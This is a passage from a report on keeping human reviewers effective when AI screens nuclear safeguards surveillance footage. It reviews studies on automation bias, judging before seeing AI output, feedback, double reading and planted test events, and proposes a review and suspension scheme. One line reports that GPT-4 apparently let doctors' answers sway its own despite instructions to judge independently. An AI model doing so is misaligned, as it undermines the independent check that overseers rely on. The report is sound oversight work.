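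*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same problem with alarm systems in general. Designers set thresholds low to avoid misses, so most alarms are false and people respond more slowly or not at all. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* also cites driving-simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings at similar rates despite different false alarm rates. In one study, drivers with an unreliable warning coped better when it failed to sound, because they had learned to ignore it. An inspectorate therefore needs to try several thresholds with its own reviewers.

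For audits to work, someone has to keep the unflagged data and make sure that people look at it. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes that computer security systems keep every item they handle without a person, and that analysts be required to review a sample regularly. Requiring the review is sensible because busy reviewers will tend to postpone a check that rarely finds anything.

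### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether people judge more independently if they record an answer before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after giving their own.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged the image before seeing the flag. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. With so few radiologists, these small differences in accuracy could be chance. Judging first made no clear difference to findings that the AI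 did not flag. Both groups averaged about three minutes per image.

The radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, so they would often have ignored the AI when it had found something they had missed. An inspectorate should therefore send such disagreements to another person instead of leaving the first reviewer to settle them.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found a clearer benefit for rare targets. Students without medical training missed fewer cancers when they searched each mammogram before the software's marks appeared, and they raised no more false alarms. In a second experiment, students could choose whether to see the marks and did so in only 34% of trials, so the software's answer should appear automatically. The paper also cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched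 less of an image at first if they knew marks would follow.

A trial with 70 doctors found no advantage in judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9%. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so deferring to it usually made sense. The trial shows that judging first can lower accuracy when the software is good, but it is weak evidence about who would catch a serious error.

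Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the doctors' first answers had influenced the AI's, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case independently. An inspectorate that wants two independent opinions must also keep the human's answer from the AI.

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's output makes most sense where a wrong answer would do far more harm than losing some of the AI's advice. It can't help with an event that no reviewer opens, so surveillance reviewers would need to combine it with audits.

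### Learning what one has missed

Inspectors rarely find out what they have missed, so experience may not make them better at finding flaws. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, tested whether feedback helps. They scanned a steel tube weld with ultrasound and copied the signals of its three cracks into clean parts of the scan. They varied the position and strength of the copies to imitate cracks of other sizes.

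Nine inspectors on a week-long advanced course searched sets of 150 images, many of which contained no crack. One group practised without feedback. After each image, the other group saw which cracks they had found or missed and where they had raised a false alarm. The researchers estimated, with 95% confidence, the crack size that each inspector would find 90% of the time. A simple rule that flagged any echo stronger than the background noise achieved 3.75 mm, and most inspectors achieved a smaller size on their first attempt.

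By the end of the week, three of the four inspectors who received feedback had improved markedly. The fourth found more small cracks but still missed some large ones, so their overall result did not improve.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Virkkunen and colleagues excluded one of the nine inspectors, whose 1,290 false alarms made the results meaningless, which left four in each group. The inspectors with feedback completed three or four full tests each, while those without completed one or two, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement. False alarms carried no penalty. All the signals came from three cracks, so the inspectors may partly have learned to recognise those three. Both groups saw varied flaws, so the experiment could not show whether varying the flaws helps.

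Planted test events could provide this kind of feedback during ordinary work, as fake weapons do in airport X-ray screening. In surveillance, the test events should vary in container, route and lighting, or reviewers may learn to recognise them instead of searching for anything unusual.

### Second readers, named reviewers and work without AI

Blind double reading can correct one reviewer's mistakes, such as dismissing a real event that the software flagged. But *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a paper on retinal photographs, notes that arbitration can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't share it.

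Settling disagreements also takes time. In the ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI sent 38% more cases to arbitration, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. In another evaluation, arbitration rose by 11% while the total number of human readings fell by 41%. In the paper's own experiment, second readers were better at correcting a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a person. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), mainly because AI raised more false alarms.

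A second program that works differently from the first may be a cheaper additional check than another human reviewer. Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, combined three kinds of model to inspect two carbon-fibre parts with 36 manufactured defects. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 17.2% higher than with a single model. For surveillance, an inspectorate could pair a cask detector with a program that detects unusual movement, though both might fail in poor light.

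Naming the person who is accountable for each judgement takes little effort, but the mixed results with students and pilots suggest it may not help much. It could also make cautious people feel safer agreeing with the software. An inspectorate can limit that risk by recording what the named person examined.

Having reviewers regularly work without AI is meant to preserve the skill and effort that audits depend on. The Polish colonoscopy results are a reason to try this, though they don't show that it works. Tunukovic and colleagues also cite research that found operators who relied on automation got worse at manual tasks. In surveillance, a reviewer could regularly watch a full week of footage in order, which would also provide context that isolated events lack.

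### Stein's controls and other proposals from 2026

Stein proposes five controls for nuclear safety reviews that use AI, but has not tested them as a package.

| Stein's control | What it would require | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | A qualified person assesses a safety-significant finding before seeing the AI's | Less deference to AI, with mixed effects on accuracy |
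| Explicit uncertainty and limits | The AI shows its assumptions, its confidence and how close a result is to a limit | Some help from confidence ratings in Sandia's experiments |
| Traceability | Every AI finding links to its source and to the relevant requirement | Easier checking of stated facts, but not of omissions |
| Manual exercises | Staff regularly do selected reviews without AI | Signs of skill loss, but no test of the remedy |
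| Accountability and monitoring | A named person answers for each judgement, and the agency tracks how reviewers behave | Mixed results for accountability |

Stein would monitor reviewers by recording how often they accept or change the AI's recommendations, how thoroughly they check them, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch. The last measure is the most informative because the right answers are known in advance. Stein also wants managers to protect reviewers who challenge the AI, even when schedules are tight.

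Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list measures for people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Much of the list, including having reviewers make their own judgment first, planting errors for them to catch and rotating them between tasks, draws on earlier research in other settings. Other items are new proposals, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also say that nobody who benefits from approving an output should review it.

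*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing oversight among people who check individual outputs, people who watch for patterns over time and can have the system retrained, and people who enforce the rules. Each group would monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting these roles on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the checking to the other. So the template can expose gaps in a plan, but Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether overseers caught more errors.

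### Where the measures conflict

Lower thresholds, audits and planted events all give reviewers more to review. If an inspectorate adds them without limit, it will lose the time savings that justified the software, and tired reviewers may search everything less carefully. A low threshold can also make audits less useful, because a reviewer who has just dismissed 100 false flags may expect the unflagged events to be harmless too.

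Monitoring reviewers can distort their behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses value once people work towards it. If managers reward disagreement with the software, for example, reviewers can reject correct flags to earn the reward. A single accuracy score can also be misleading. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI recommendations made people more inclined to answer "yes" while their overall performance stayed the same. An inspectorate should therefore record misses and false alarms separately.

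Planted test events are riskier in safeguards than in airport screening. At an airport, a test image that staff forget to remove usually only delays a passenger. If a planted cask movement entered the official safeguards record, the IAEA might accuse a state based on an image the agency's own staff had made. A state facing a genuine finding could also claim that the evidence was a leftover test. Planted events must therefore exist only in a separate review copy, and someone other than the reviewer must check every reported event against the original recording. Reviewers also have to treat every suspicious event as real until that person confirms it was a test.

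### A review scheme for one camera

The following scheme applies these measures to the Joint Research Centre's example of 700 events in six months, 11 of them flagged. The numbers of reviews and the limits for suspending the tool are illustrative. An inspectorate would have to set its own, depending on the material and other instruments at the site.

The scheme needs two reviewers and a test manager. The test manager makes the planted events, keeps the results and can suspend the tool, but is not responsible for saving time.

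| Who | What they open | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | All flagged events | 11 |
| First reviewer | A random tenth of the 689 unflagged events | 69 |
| First reviewer | Planted events | 20 |
| Second reviewer | The 11 flagged events, any others that the first reviewer queried, and some cleared events to disguise them | About 25 |
| Either reviewer, in turn | One random week of footage, in order and without AI | About 27 |
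| Total | | About 152 |

People would open 78% fewer events than if they reviewed all 700. If they opened only the flagged events, they would open 98% fewer. The total doesn't include the time needed to make planted events and settle disagreements.

The first reviewer receives the 100 events in random order, without the flags. For each one, the reviewer can look at earlier and later images and the operator's declaration before recording what moved and whether the event needs a query. The program then shows whether the software flagged the event. At the end of the session, the reviewer learns which planted events they found and which they missed.

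The second reviewer sees neither the first reviewer's judgement nor the flags. If the two disagree, they examine the event together. If they still can't explain it, they ask the operator or check another instrument. Any real event that remains suspicious goes through the normal safeguards follow-up.

The test manager also runs the 20 planted events through the screening software, so that each one tests the software and the reviewer separately. The planted events should include only movements that the inspectorate has decided the software must catch, such as an unfamiliar container or a cask half hidden by a crane. A fifth of the first reviewer's events are planted, so targets are much more common than in ordinary footage. This may keep the reviewer alert, but it probably also makes their score overstate how well they would search a normal week of footage.

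For each event, the review log records the first judgement, the software's answer, the final judgement and who made each judgement. For each half-year, it also records the software's and the reviewers' misses and false alarms on the planted events, and how often reviewers disagreed with the software. The official safeguards record contains only real events.

Any of three results would suspend the tool at this camera:

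- A reviewer finds a relevant event in the unflagged footage. One is enough, because a random tenth that contains one missed event suggests about ten in total. Even a declared cask transfer counts, since the software should have flagged it.
- The software misses three or more of the 20 planted events. If its true miss rate for such events were 5%, this would happen about 8% of the time. At a true rate of 30%, it would happen about 96% of the time.
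- The camera's view or the operator's equipment changes. The tool then stays suspended until it passes a new test.

If the first reviewer misses seven or more planted events, the second reviewer rereads the whole batch and the first gets more training. A reviewer who normally finds 80% of such events would still miss that many about 9% of the time, so one poor result should not affect anyone's job.

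Six months without bad results would be only weak evidence that the tool is reliable, because a random sample of one tenth would probably include no missed events.

After a suspension, inspectors would review the roughly 600 unexamined events from that half-year, then check older recordings to find when the problem began. The inspectorate therefore has to keep those recordings and have enough trained staff. Without the staff, suspending the tool would leave most of the camera's footage unreviewed, and the test manager would be under pressure to keep the tool in use.
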